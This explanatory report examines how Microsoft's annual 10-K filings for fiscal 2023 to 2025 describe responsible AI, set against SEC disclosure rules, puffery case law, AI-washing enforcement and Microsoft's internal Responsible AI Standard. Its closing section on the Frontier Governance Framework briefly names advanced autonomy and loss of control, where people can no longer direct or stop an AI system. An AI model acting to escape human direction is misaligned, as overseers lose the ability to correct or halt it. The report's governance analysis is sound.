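# "Responsible AI" in the business section of Microsoft's annual reports, fiscal years 2023 to 2025

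## What is the business section of a 10-K, and what legal weight do its words carry?

Form 10-K is the annual report that most US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Microsoft files its report each July for the fiscal year that ended on June 30, so the fiscal year 2023 report covers July 2022 through June 2023. Item 1 of the form describes the company's business. In a few sentences of that section, Microsoft told investors in its reports for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 that it approaches artificial intelligence responsibly.

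"Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for efforts to keep AI systems fair, safe and answerable to people. In 2018 Microsoft published six principles for its AI work: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In 2019 it set up the Office of Responsible AI, which writes internal AI rules and reviews high-risk uses. That year it also created its internal Responsible AI Standard, which turns the principles into requirements for product teams. It made the second version public in June 2022. How far an investor can rely on a statement about this work depends on the kind of document it appears in and on the possible consequences for the company if it is wrong.

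### The 10-K and the documents around it

A 10-K follows a fixed order of topics. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K*, a guide for ordinary investors, Item 1 covers the company's main products and services, subsidiaries and markets, and may also cover competition, regulation and labor issues. Item 1A, the risk factors, lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities. The guide adds that in practice companies use Item 1A to describe the risks and say little there about how they address them. A company that wants to present its AI work as careful will therefore tend to do so in Item 1, and will put the warning that its AI might harm people or attract lawsuits in Item 1A. Someone who reads only one section gets a one-sided picture. In Microsoft's fiscal 2023 filing, Item 1 starts on page 4 and Item 1A on page 23.

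Companies write 10-Ks for investors and financial analysts, but journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers read them too. So do SEC staff, who must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years and can send the company comments. The SEC does not write the filings or vouch for them.

People often confuse the 10-K with the proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, typically a month or two after the 10-K. The proxy statement sets out the matters for a vote, including any shareholder proposals and the board's replies. Companies usually put their information on directors and executive pay there too and refer to it from the 10-K, as Microsoft did in 2023. A dispute between shareholders and the board over AI policy would appear in the proxy statement, and the company would not have to mention it in Item 1.

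The other is the annual report to shareholders, sometimes a colorful, illustrated publication. Some companies send shareholders the 10-K instead, but Microsoft publishes a separate version that opens with a letter from its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The letter is not part of the 10-K, and the officers' certifications (explained below) do not cover it, although the general ban on securities fraud does. A line from the letter can easily be misquoted as part of the 10-K, which has a different legal status.

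In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to end the requirement that companies deliver an annual report to shareholders, and to rescind Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals in a company's proxy statement. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that annual reports are easier to find and read than 10-Ks and sometimes contain extra information. If the SEC adopts the proposals, the 10-K will matter more as a record of what a company tells its shareholders about AI, because companies will publish less alongside it.

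### What Item 1 has to contain

Item 101 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, sets out what Item 1 of a 10-K must contain. *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) made the first significant changes to Item 101 in more than 30 years, and they took effect on November 9, 2020. The SEC wanted filings to be more readable, with less repetition and less unimportant information.

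The amended rule relies mostly on a general principle that a company should discuss whatever is material to an understanding of its business. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), and courts also apply it to decisions to buy and sell securities. The rule lists example topics, which the SEC describes as non-exclusive, including products, the status of development work, market trends, competition, important resources such as patents, and staff. The list also includes material changes to a previously disclosed business strategy, which is relevant to Microsoft because it has rebuilt much of its business around AI.

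The requirement on government regulation bears more directly on AI governance. Before 2020 it singled out environmental law, but it now covers all material government regulation. According to Deloitte's *SEC Modernizes Certain Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*, a company must describe the material effects that complying with regulations may have on its capital expenditures, earnings and competitive position. So if an AI law forced Microsoft to spend enough on testing and paperwork to matter to a reasonable investor, Microsoft would have to describe that effect in Item 1.

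No SEC rule requires a company to describe its AI ethics programme. The regulation topic concerns the cost of obeying the law, which a company can discuss without mentioning its internal principles or who enforces them. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), SEC staff said in June 2024 that existing requirements could apply to material information about AI, and that they would check whether companies had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects. On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on behalf of investors, recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how the board oversees it. Neither the staff's statement nor the committee's recommendation is a Commission rule, so most of what Microsoft writes about its principles in Item 1 is voluntary.

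### How a sentence in a 10-K can get a company into trouble

Voluntary statements in a 10-K still carry liability. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The certification covers the business section (Item 1) as well as the financial statements.

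The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud provision, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. Investors can sue under the rule, but they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement of material fact knowingly or at least recklessly, that they relied on the statement (in practice, often by buying at a market price that reflected it), and that they lost money when the truth came out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that private investors cannot sue under this part of the rule over a pure omission, meaning one that does not make anything the company said misleading. It is therefore hard to sue a company under Rule 10b-5 for never mentioning its AI review process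 in a 10-K.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. In a private suit, the company escapes liability if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. Microsoft put a note invoking the act at the front of its fiscal 2023 filing. The note lists the business section among the places where such statements may appear, and includes "strategy," "plan" and "will" among the words that generally identify them. The safe harbor does not cover claims about present or past facts, and it does not bind the SEC. JD Supra's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable* reproduces a warning about forward-looking claims from Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement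 director, that some firms would announce AI technology before developing it, or never follow through at all.

The legal doctrine that matters most for responsible AI is puffery, the courts' word for statements so vague or promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on them. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), shareholders sued the health insurer Cigna after the government barred it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. Cigna had written in its 10-K that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the applicable requirements, and its code of ethics praised integrity. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the suit. It found the statements too generic to rely on and noted that Cigna had made them alongside remarks about how complicated the rules were. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Meyer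 v. JinkoSolar* (2014), in which a solar-panel maker had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock environmental teams while allegedly failing to stop serious pollution. That suit had been allowed to proceed because the detail gave investors the impression that the system worked.

Rulings from New York do not bind courts in Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. But the appeals court that covers Washington reached a similar result in 2017, when it rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics.

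### Two sentences compared

If a company writes in its 10-K, "We are committed to responsible AI," an investor would have difficulty proving the statement false. A harmful product would not disprove it, because a committed company can still fail. A small budget would not disprove it either, because the statement gives no amount. "Responsible" also has no agreed measure. The investor's best evidence would be internal messages in which executives admitted that the commitment was a sham. Even then, the company would argue that the phrase was puffery and that nobody bought shares because of it, and it would probably win under the reasoning in *Cigna*.

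If the company instead writes, "Every high-risk system is reviewed before release," an investor (or the SEC, which can demand documents) knows to ask for the company's definition of high-risk, a list of the systems that met it, and the dates of each system's release and review. One high-risk system released without a review would make the sentence untrue. To win a lawsuit, investors would also have to show reliance and a loss, and the company could argue that a single lapse in a minor product was immaterial or an honest mistake. Those defenses would look weak if records showed that staff had skipped dozens of reviews and that executives knew.

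The second sentence could also be literally true but misleading. If the reviewers spent ten minutes on each system and had no power to stop a release, an investor could argue that the company had told a half-truth. If the company instead wrote "we will review every high-risk system," the safe harbor may protect the statement in a private suit because it is about the future.

A specific statement tells investors more than a vague one, but it also exposes the company to more risk. Since no rule requires either, a cautious lawyer will prefer the vague one. Vague wording in a 10-K is therefore poor evidence of whether a company has a working programme behind it.

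### The SEC's cases on "AI washing"

The SEC's cases over false AI claims have concerned statements that can be checked. The agency calls the practice "AI washing," after the "greenwashing" of environmental claims. The SEC (2024) announced its first settlements in such cases on March 18, 2024, with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it lacked that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." They paid $225,000 and $175,000, respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. Grewal then warned public companies that the same could happen to them. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) reported that later that year the SEC settled with another adviser over claims of automated AI trading and also charged the parent company's chief executive and a board member.

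In January 2025 the SEC announced a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. *SEC Enforcement Announces First "AI Washing" Case Against a Public Company* (2025), from TheCorporateCounsel.net, a site for securities lawyers, calls it the first such case against a public company, though its author was only "pretty sure" of that. According to the order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto wrote in five registration statements (the documents a company files when it offers securities) that its product eliminated human order taking. The SEC checked that claim against who was entering the orders. In the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a later version they still entered about 70%. Presto had also reported that more than 95% of orders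 went through without intervention, but that figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one of its executives had complained internally that the company was giving investors that sort of number while humans processed all the orders.

The SEC based its case against Presto on section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act and on the requirement that companies file accurate reports, not on Rule 10b-5. Section 17(a)(2) covers the sale of securities, and a company can violate it through carelessness alone. The SEC also found that Presto lacked proper procedures for controlling its disclosures. Presto settled without admitting the findings, and the SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty because the company had cooperated and taken steps to fix the problems.

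These cases concerned what a technology could do or whose it was, and none tested a general claim to be ethical or responsible. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, an article for the New York State Bar Association, argues that oversight of AI claims lacks dedicated rules and that the SEC should enforce existing anti-fraud laws much more aggressively. Tougher enforcement would not solve the puffery problem, because vague statements would remain just as hard to disprove.

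As of late 2026 the SEC has no rule specifically on AI disclosure, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose less overall. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he complained about how much the regulation had grown. The agency is reviewing all of it and aims to limit its requirements to what a reasonable investor would consider important. A shorter Regulation S-K would give companies even less reason to describe programmes that no rule mentions.

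SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in the agency's fiscal year 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm warns clients not to assume that this means lower risk, because the agency's leaders say they do not measure success by case counts and want staff to pursue fraud more actively. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters that the SEC is examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). He said he was concerned about whether investors get accurate information about material risks, at a time of worry about an AI bubble and circular deals between AI companies. Reuters named no company under examination.

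## What did each year's filing say about responsible AI and AI strategy?

In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft filed a 10-K with very little about AI at the front. The introduction to Item 1 in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2022) has one sentence saying that AI capabilities were "rapidly advancing," followed by a longer one about the metaverse. Neither the introduction nor the account of Microsoft's products and ambitions that follows it commits the company to responsible AI, lists any principles or mentions OpenAI. By then the six principles were four years old, and Microsoft had been an investor in OpenAI for three years. The sentences on responsible AI that appeared a year later therefore told investors about an existing policy, at a time when AI had become central to what Microsoft sold.

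### Fiscal 2023: the six principles

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2023) discusses AI throughout its introduction. The company said it was investing in AI across its products, from Teams and Outlook to Bing and Xbox, and adding generative AI to them to deliver "copilot capability for all services across the Microsoft Cloud." Copilot is Microsoft's name for AI assistants that work inside other software. Item 1 describes Copilots for programmers (GitHub Copilot), office documents (Microsoft 365 Copilot) and Windows. It also describes the chat version of the Bing search engine, which Microsoft had launched that February.

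Microsoft ended the introduction with two sentences on responsibility. In one, it committed to "making the promise of AI real – and doing it responsibly." In the other, it listed all six principles, from fairness to accountability, and said they guide its work. It did not explain what any principle requires of a product team, or who decides what to do when a principle conflicts with a launch date.

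The phrase "responsible AI" appears later, in a passage about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft wrote that organizations were using Azure's AI services "with the proper enterprise-level and responsible AI protections." This is a sales claim about a product, which is a little easier to check than a statement of values because a customer can ask which protections Azure includes. But Microsoft named none, and "proper" is vague.

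Microsoft gave more space to OpenAI than to responsible AI. In four sentences it described a long-term partnership, its use of OpenAI's models across consumer and business products, Azure's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and its growing investment in supercomputers for OpenAI's research. Its list of AI competitors included products from Amazon, Google and Meta, but none from OpenAI. The partnership complicates the commitment to the principles because Microsoft was building much of its strategy on models that another company had trained. It did not tell investors whether "our work" included checking those models before release, or whether OpenAI had agreed to anything similar.

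In Item 1, Microsoft described seven engineering groups, including Cloud and AI, Microsoft Security, and Technology and Research, but did not mention a role for any of them in responsible AI. The product lists for its three business segments do not mention responsible AI either. The 2023 version also has no section on government regulation.

### Fiscal 2024: a promise in the first sentence

In its *Form 10-K* (2024), Microsoft moved responsibility to the first sentence of Item 1, which describes a company committed to making digital technology and AI "available broadly and doing so responsibly." The mission statement, which had opened the section in 2022 and 2023, now follows that sentence. At the end of the introduction, Microsoft added that it was committed to ensuring that AI is "responsibly designed and built with safety and security from the outset."

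The filing no longer includes the list of principles. Its new sentences keep safety and security, each of which was half of a listed principle ("reliability and safety" and "privacy and security"), but have no counterpart to fairness, transparency or accountability. Inclusiveness has at most a faint counterpart in Microsoft's belief that AI should be "as empowering across communities as it is powerful." Safety and security are also the parts of the list closest to ordinary engineering. A company can promise them without raising the question of whom its systems treat unfairly or who is accountable for the results.

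Elsewhere, Microsoft expanded the Azure phrase to "responsible AI and safety and security protections" and added that a toolkit called Azure AI Studio would help customers deploy and use models safely.

The AI strategy had also broadened from putting assistants into products to include selling the technology used to build and run them. Microsoft called this technology the "Copilot stack" and described it as a selection of AI models, including some from partners, with the tools and computing infrastructure to run them. The company had introduced two chips of its own, Azure Maia for AI workloads and Azure Cobalt for general computing. It now listed eight engineering groups, including a new one called Microsoft AI, which was responsible for consumer products such as Copilot and Bing and for developing advanced models.

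In the 2024 filing, Microsoft described OpenAI as both a partner and a competitor. It repeated the four sentences about the partnership word for word, but it also listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the "emerging competitors" to its AI products, and named OpenAI again among the rivals to its search and advertising business. It noted that many of its AI competitors were also current or potential partners. In its description of Azure, Microsoft replaced the 2023 mention of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with "a variety of large language models." These changes, together with the new chips and the new group, suggest that Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI, though it did not tell investors so.

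Offering a wider choice of models also made the new commitment harder to keep, because Microsoft has much less control over the design of models it only distributes than over the design of its own. It did not explain how it would ensure that other companies had designed their models responsibly.

### The 2024 regulatory governance framework

The most detailed passage on responsible AI in the three filings is under "Government Regulation," a heading added in 2024. Microsoft wrote there that it had set up a "regulatory governance framework" to keep up with new legal obligations around the world. The framework would initially focus on "Responsible AI, Privacy, Digital Safety, and Cybersecurity."

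Microsoft outlined how a regulation passes through the company. Suppose that a government requires companies to test hiring software for bias. (The example is hypothetical, as Microsoft gave none.) The steps would be as follows:

1. Microsoft's legal and regulatory experts read the law. The filing's word is "ingest."
2. The same experts write internal standards and guidance on how to meet them, such as which tests to run and which records to keep.
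3. "When appropriate," they work with engineers on products that monitor compliance. One might flag any hiring tool that has no test results on file.
4. The business teams run the compliance programme with support from lawyers, and prepare reports for regulators and customers.
5. Internal auditors review the programmes and processes.

This is much easier to check than anything Microsoft wrote about its principles, because it depends on whether the standards in step 2 and the audit reports in step 5 exist.

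The process has limits. It begins with a law, so it does not apply where a government has not regulated AI. It deals with compliance, and a product can comply with every rule and still treat people unfairly. The business teams manage the programmes that apply to them, and Microsoft did not mention anyone with the power to stop a release. The only compliance functions it called independent were those required by the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers competition among the largest online platforms, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other online risks. Neither law is mainly about AI. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not appear in Item 1 in any of the three years.

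Microsoft did not name the Office of Responsible AI or the Responsible AI Standard in Item 1 in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Someone who already knew about the Standard might guess that it was among the "standards" in step 2, but an investor who relied on Item 1 would not learn that it exists. Lack of space does not explain the omission, since the 2023 Item 1 named Microsoft's employee counseling programme and reported that the company had protected 12,270 acres of land in Belize. Microsoft gave no figures on responsible AI in any of the three years, such as how many systems it had reviewed or how many staff reviewed them.

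### Fiscal 2025: fewer details

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025) keeps the promise in the opening sentence but shortens the second commitment to "designing and deploying AI responsibly with safety and security from the outset." The new wording is broader because "deploying" covers the release and use of a system, which "designed and built" did not. This suits a company that distributes other companies' models. The commitment is also weaker, because it drops the word "ensure." It no longer mentions communities.

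In its 2025 filing, Microsoft replaced its description of the governance framework with "comprehensive compliance programs across our operations." It wrote that it monitors regulatory developments and puts in place "policies, controls, and technical safeguards" to meet legal standards. It still mentioned the business teams, the internal auditors and the two EU laws, but no longer mentioned the four domains, the experts who turned laws into standards or the engineers who built monitoring products. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that it "intended to create" a unified approach to compliance, and in 2025 it claimed to have one. The new wording is closer to the general assurances about policies and procedures that the court in *Cigna* treated as puffery.

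Microsoft also dropped the Azure phrase about responsible AI protections. Its one-sentence description of Azure AI Foundry, a platform on which developers build and manage AI applications, included no safety feature. Microsoft wrote, "We prioritize security above all else," but gave responsible AI no comparable priority.

Microsoft made one addition, in the last part of Item 1, where it tells investors what they can find on its websites. In the fiscal 2023 and 2024 filings, it listed reports on sustainability, responsible sourcing, accessibility, digital trust and public policy. In the fiscal 2025 filing, about a year after its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, it put responsible AI first on the list. Microsoft states in the next paragraph that the information on these websites is "not part of, or incorporated by reference into" the filing, so the officers who certify the 10-K do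 not vouch for it.

On strategy, Microsoft now claimed that its AI products "span every layer of the technology stack," from chips and data centers to models and finished applications. It also wrote about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Item 1 did not mention OpenAI, either as a partner or as a competitor, so an investor who read only that section would not have learned whose models Microsoft relied on. The omission does not necessarily mean the companies had quarreled, because Microsoft removed every competitor's name that year, including Apple, Google and Amazon, and still listed OpenAI as a strategic partner in the risk factors. But removing competitors' names does not explain why Microsoft also cut the four sentences on the partnership.

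### The wording side by side

| | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commitment | "making the promise of AI real – and doing it responsibly" | "available broadly and doing so responsibly"; "responsibly designed and built with safety and security from the outset" | "available broadly and doing so responsibly"; "designing and deploying AI responsibly with safety and security from the outset" |
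| The six principles | All listed | No list | No list |
| Azure | "enterprise-level and responsible AI protections" | "responsible AI and safety and security protections" | No such phrase |
| Government regulation | No such section | Framework for "Responsible AI, Privacy, Digital Safety, and Cybersecurity" | "comprehensive compliance programs"; no domains |
| Responsible AI among the reports on Microsoft's website | No | No | Yes |
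| Office of Responsible AI and Responsible AI Standard | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI strategy | "copilot capability for all services across the Microsoft Cloud" | "Copilot stack"; Maia and Cobalt chips | "every layer of the technology stack" |
| OpenAI | Partner | Partner and competitor | Not mentioned |
| Length of Item 1 | 19 pages | 17 pages | 13 pages |

### Retreat or trimming?

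Microsoft may have been backing away from its commitments on AI when it cut detail about responsible AI, or it may have been shortening Item 1 as a whole.

Most of the 2025 changes look like general trimming. Item 1 was about a third shorter than in 2023, and Microsoft cut material unrelated to AI ethics, including the number of its patents, the cities where it has operations centers and the whole list of engineering groups. The section on corporate social responsibility ran about two pages in 2023 and covered climate, racial inequity and digital skills. By 2025, only a paragraph on sustainability remained, plus a line elsewhere about AI training. The regulation passage lost roughly a quarter of its words, a smaller share than Item 1 as a whole. It also needed editing because the sentence that introduced the framework in 2024 was ungrammatical.

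Microsoft trimmed its discussion of responsible AI in the same way as its discussion of climate, keeping a general commitment in the filing and leaving the details to a website. In 2024 it admitted in Item 1 that it was not yet on track to reduce its indirect emissions or its water use. In 2025 it wrote of "meaningful progress" and referred readers to its separate environmental report. The climate edits favored Microsoft, because they removed an admission of failure from the 10-K but left the aspiration in.

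The risk factors are also evidence against a retreat. In 2023 Microsoft warned that the success of its acquisitions would depend partly on whether the companies it bought could meet its policies in areas such as data governance, privacy and cybersecurity. The 2025 version of that warning adds digital safety and responsible AI. The 10-K therefore still lists all four domains of the framework as areas where Microsoft has policies, though they are no longer in Item 1.

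Trimming explains the loss of the six principles less well. In 2024, Microsoft dropped the 21-word sentence that listed them. Item 1 shrank by only two pages that year, and the text about responsible AI was growing. The timing also counts against the idea that political pressure over diversity programmes had made "fairness" and "inclusiveness" awkward words for American companies. Microsoft didn't remove its diversity text from Item 1 until 2025. The 2024 filing, the first without the principles, still had a section on racial injustice and called diversity and inclusion "core to our business."

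A likelier explanation is that Microsoft changed what it wanted to tell investors. In 2024 it replaced a list of values with an account of how it complies with the law, which is closer to what Item 101 requires. Legal caution would lead to much the same edits, because it favors vague wording. Item 1 doesn't explain the changes, and the wording alone doesn't show whether Microsoft was being cautious or had lost interest.

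Microsoft's statements on responsibility grew from 34 words in 2023, in two sentences of the introduction, to 47 in 2025, in the opening sentence and a later commitment. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) repeats both 2025 statements on responsible AI word for word and leaves the compliance passage almost unchanged, even though Item 1 was cut again, to 11 pages, and a long account of individual licensing agreements was reduced to two sentences. Microsoft has evidently settled on this wording, and it has not put the six principles back in the introduction.

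## Where does Microsoft describe the Office of Responsible AI and the Standard, and how do they work?

Microsoft is far more specific about what could go wrong with AI in Item 1A than in Item 1, but it does not name the Office of Responsible AI or the Responsible AI Standard in its AI risk factor in any of the three years. The 2023 proxy statement mentions the Standard without explaining it. An investor has to read the rules and reports on Microsoft's website to learn how the Office and the Standard work.

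### The warnings in Item 1A

In fiscal 2023, Microsoft warned that its algorithms or training methods may be flawed, that datasets may be insufficient or biased, and that AI systems may produce offensive, illegal or otherwise harmful content. It also said that poor practices "by Microsoft or others" could harm customers or society, and that people might have to review some AI output.

Several of these warnings correspond to principles in that year's Item 1. For example, Microsoft told investors in Item 1 that fairness guides its work and in the warnings that its data may be biased. These statements are compatible because a company can pursue fairness without achieving it.

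In fiscal 2024, Microsoft added "inaccurate" to its description of what AI might produce. It also cited current copyright claims, named the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI, and warned about products that are "contrary to our responsible AI policies and practices." With that warning, Microsoft acknowledged that it might sell AI that violates these policies, but it did not tell investors what they require.

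In two other 2024 risk factors, Microsoft warned that its efforts to control inappropriate uses of its AI may fail and that customers may deploy its AI in high-risk situations. It added that its products may "increasingly affect personal health and safety," a warning it had applied to internet-connected devices the year before. The same risk factor in the 2025 filing omits that sentence.

In fiscal 2025, Microsoft extended its warning about human review to AI agents that act autonomously. It also described a growing split between countries over how to handle AI's ethical problems. Its AI risk factor no longer mentioned the AI Act or the executive order, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, but a separate list of legal risks still included the AI Act. Microsoft also listed "responsible AI failures," along with data breaches, among the events that could damage its reputation.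 These changes made the warnings in Item 1A more detailed, while the assurances in Item 1 became less specific.

Almost all of these warnings are hypothetical. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers Washington state held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has materialized. In 2024, after hackers linked to a foreign state had broken into its email accounts, Microsoft updated its cybersecurity warnings to state that attackers "have gained unauthorized access." It did not similarly update its warnings about AI output, even though a shareholder proposal in its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2023* (2023) quotes the company telling users that Bing "will sometimes misrepresent the information it finds." Microsoft was more direct with Bing's users than with its shareholders,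 but a lawsuit over this difference would probably fail because investors could hardly claim that a chatbot's mistakes surprised them.

### What the proxy statements add

The board's letters in the 2023 and 2024 proxy statements discuss AI. In the October 2023 letter, the directors wrote of a responsibility to ensure that people use AI responsibly, and listed the six principles. Satya Nadella's letters in the same proxy statements are invitations to the annual meeting and do not mention AI.

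The 2023 proxy statement also says that the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees this work. Microsoft listed responsible AI as one of the committee's nine subjects, along with climate, antitrust, trade and privacy. The proxy statement mentions the Standard in the board's argument against a proposal on weapons development, where Microsoft wrote that it shares its "own internal Responsible AI Standard" with customers such as the military.

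Microsoft told shareholders who had criticized the closure of an ethics team that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. It said 129 of them did so full time, and for the rest it was a core part of a wider job.

Microsoft dropped the six principles from Item 1 in July 2024, but its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) included them three months later. The board listed all six in its letter, and the governance section described them as values that "guide our work every day." Microsoft also moved responsible AI from second to first among the five initiatives it highlighted for shareholders. A company abandoning its principles would be unlikely to do this, so the cut in Item 1 looks more like a decision about what belongs in a 10-K.

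The 2024 proxy statement is also clearer about who oversees what. The full board oversees the risks of Microsoft's AI strategy, such as a bad investment, while the committee helps the board oversee AI governance and regulation. Management regularly updates the committee on whether Microsoft can design, build and use AI "in a way that meets regulatory expectations." Meeting regulatory expectations, like the compliance framework in that year's Item 1, is a narrower test than the six principles.

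In the same document, Microsoft described OpenAI as a separate organization that sources its own training data. This partly answers a question that Item 1 left open, because it means Microsoft's assurances about training data do not extend to OpenAI, whose models Microsoft was putting in its products.

The main passages on responsible AI in the two proxy statements do not name the Office, so a shareholder could learn from them which directors oversee the work but not which unit of the company writes the rules.

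### What the Office does

The Office writes the rules, reviews sensitive uses of AI, helps employees and customers apply the rules, and contributes to public policy. People in the product teams do much of the daily work, which is why the staffing figures include so many part-timers.

Natasha Crampton leads the Office as Chief Responsible AI Officer. She still held that title in September 2026, when she signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The previous year's report had two authors, Crampton and Teresa Hutson, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*. Hutson's missing signature in 2026 is weak evidence of a reorganization. Crampton's foreword describes an overhaul of the Standard but does not mention any restructuring of the Office.

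### The Standard: from a principle to a test result

On its website, Microsoft defines each principle in a short sentence. Transparency, for example, means that "AI systems should be understandable." A product team could not test its work against a sentence like that, so the Standard breaks the principles into goals and the goals into requirements.

Version 2 of the Standard, from June 2022, has 17 goals. Five cover accountability, three each cover transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two cover privacy and security, and one covers inclusiveness. The last three mostly direct teams to Microsoft's existing rules on privacy, security and accessibility. The inclusiveness goal therefore adds little in practice beyond making products accessible to people with disabilities.

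One of the Standard's fairness goals, for example, is that a product should work about equally well for different demographic groups. To meet it, a team has to identify the groups that might get worse service, check whether its data represents them, and set in advance the lowest acceptable performance and the largest acceptable gap between groups. Then it runs the tests and records the results.

Suppose the product is a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. The team decides that the tool may get at most 10% of words wrong for any group, and that error rates may differ by at most 3 percentage points between groups. In testing, the error rate is 6% for most speakers but 14% for speakers of one regional dialect. The tool fails both requirements, and a reviewer can see this in a table of error rates.

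The team must then try to fix the tool. If the team cannot close the gap, it must document why and tell customers which groups will get worse results. This requires Microsoft to measure unfairness and disclose what remains, which is much more than it promises in Item 1. The Standard does not automatically ban the release or guarantee equal treatment.

In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five companies, including Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Crampton acknowledged in 2022 that Microsoft's pre-release testing had not adequately covered the variety in people's speech.

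### From proposal to release

Under version 2, the fairness tests are one part of a longer process. The team building the transcription tool would begin with an impact assessment, a form that it fills in early in development. On it, the team would describe what the tool is for, who will use it, whom it could affect, and how it could fail or be misused. For example, the team might write that the tool could transcribe a dose incorrectly and put the wrong number in a patient's record. The team has to update the form at least once a year and whenever it adds a new use.

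The team must also check whether the tool counts as a sensitive use. Microsoft applies that label to AI that could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, such as getting a job or a loan
- cause physical or psychological injury
- threaten human rights

A wrong dose could injure a patient, so the team has to report the tool to the Office. The Office's reviewers might require a doctor to approve every transcript before it enters the record. They can pass difficult or novel cases to more senior people. A tool that drafts marketing emails would normally skip this review, but its team would still have to complete the impact assessment.

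This step relies on teams to report themselves, so a team that overlooked the risk of injury, or wanted to avoid delay, might never contact the Office. A second check reduces that danger. According to the web edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, teams identify, measure and manage risks, and a central process then verifies before release that the teams have handled those risks appropriately.

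Item 1 left open who can stop a release, and a central check partly answers that question. The word "verify" implies that a reviewer can refuse to approve a product. But the headline figures in the 2026 report count reviews, not refusals, so an outsider cannot tell whether reviewers often refuse.

### The 2026 overhaul

Version 2 of the Standard dates from before ChatGPT, and Microsoft has since replaced its structure. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the new Standard sorts requirements by layer of technology (models, platform services and applications) and by whether Microsoft develops or deploys that layer. Some core requirements always apply. Other requirements apply only in particular situations, and Microsoft can change them as AI develops. Microsoft applies some of its strictest measures to systems with the most significant hacking abilities.

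The transcription tool might use an OpenAI model, run on Microsoft's cloud, and reach doctors through a Microsoft application. Under the new structure, Microsoft could set different requirements for OpenAI's model and its own application. This suits its current business much better than rules for a single system with one developer. It also fits with Microsoft adding "deploying" to Item 1 in 2025.

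The overhaul also responds to AI agents. An agent's risks depend on the tools and data it can reach as well as on the model, and tests before release are less informative for an agent that keeps a memory and acts for weeks. Microsoft has therefore put more emphasis on monitoring after release and on controls that let administrators block an agent or require approval before it does something irreversible.

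### The Frontier Governance Framework

In February 2025 Microsoft published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate set of rules for its most capable models. It had promised such rules at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The framework deals with a few abilities that could endanger large numbers of people, while the Standard deals with harms from all kinds of AI products. The framework's first version covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, including the ability to carry out AI research.

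Microsoft first runs relatively quick tests to see whether a model might be near the frontier in one of these areas. If so, specialists examine it in more depth and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating requires stronger security and safeguards, and senior executives or their delegates decide whether to deploy the model. Microsoft has committed that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

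By September 2026, Microsoft had updated the framework to address loss of control, the danger that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system.

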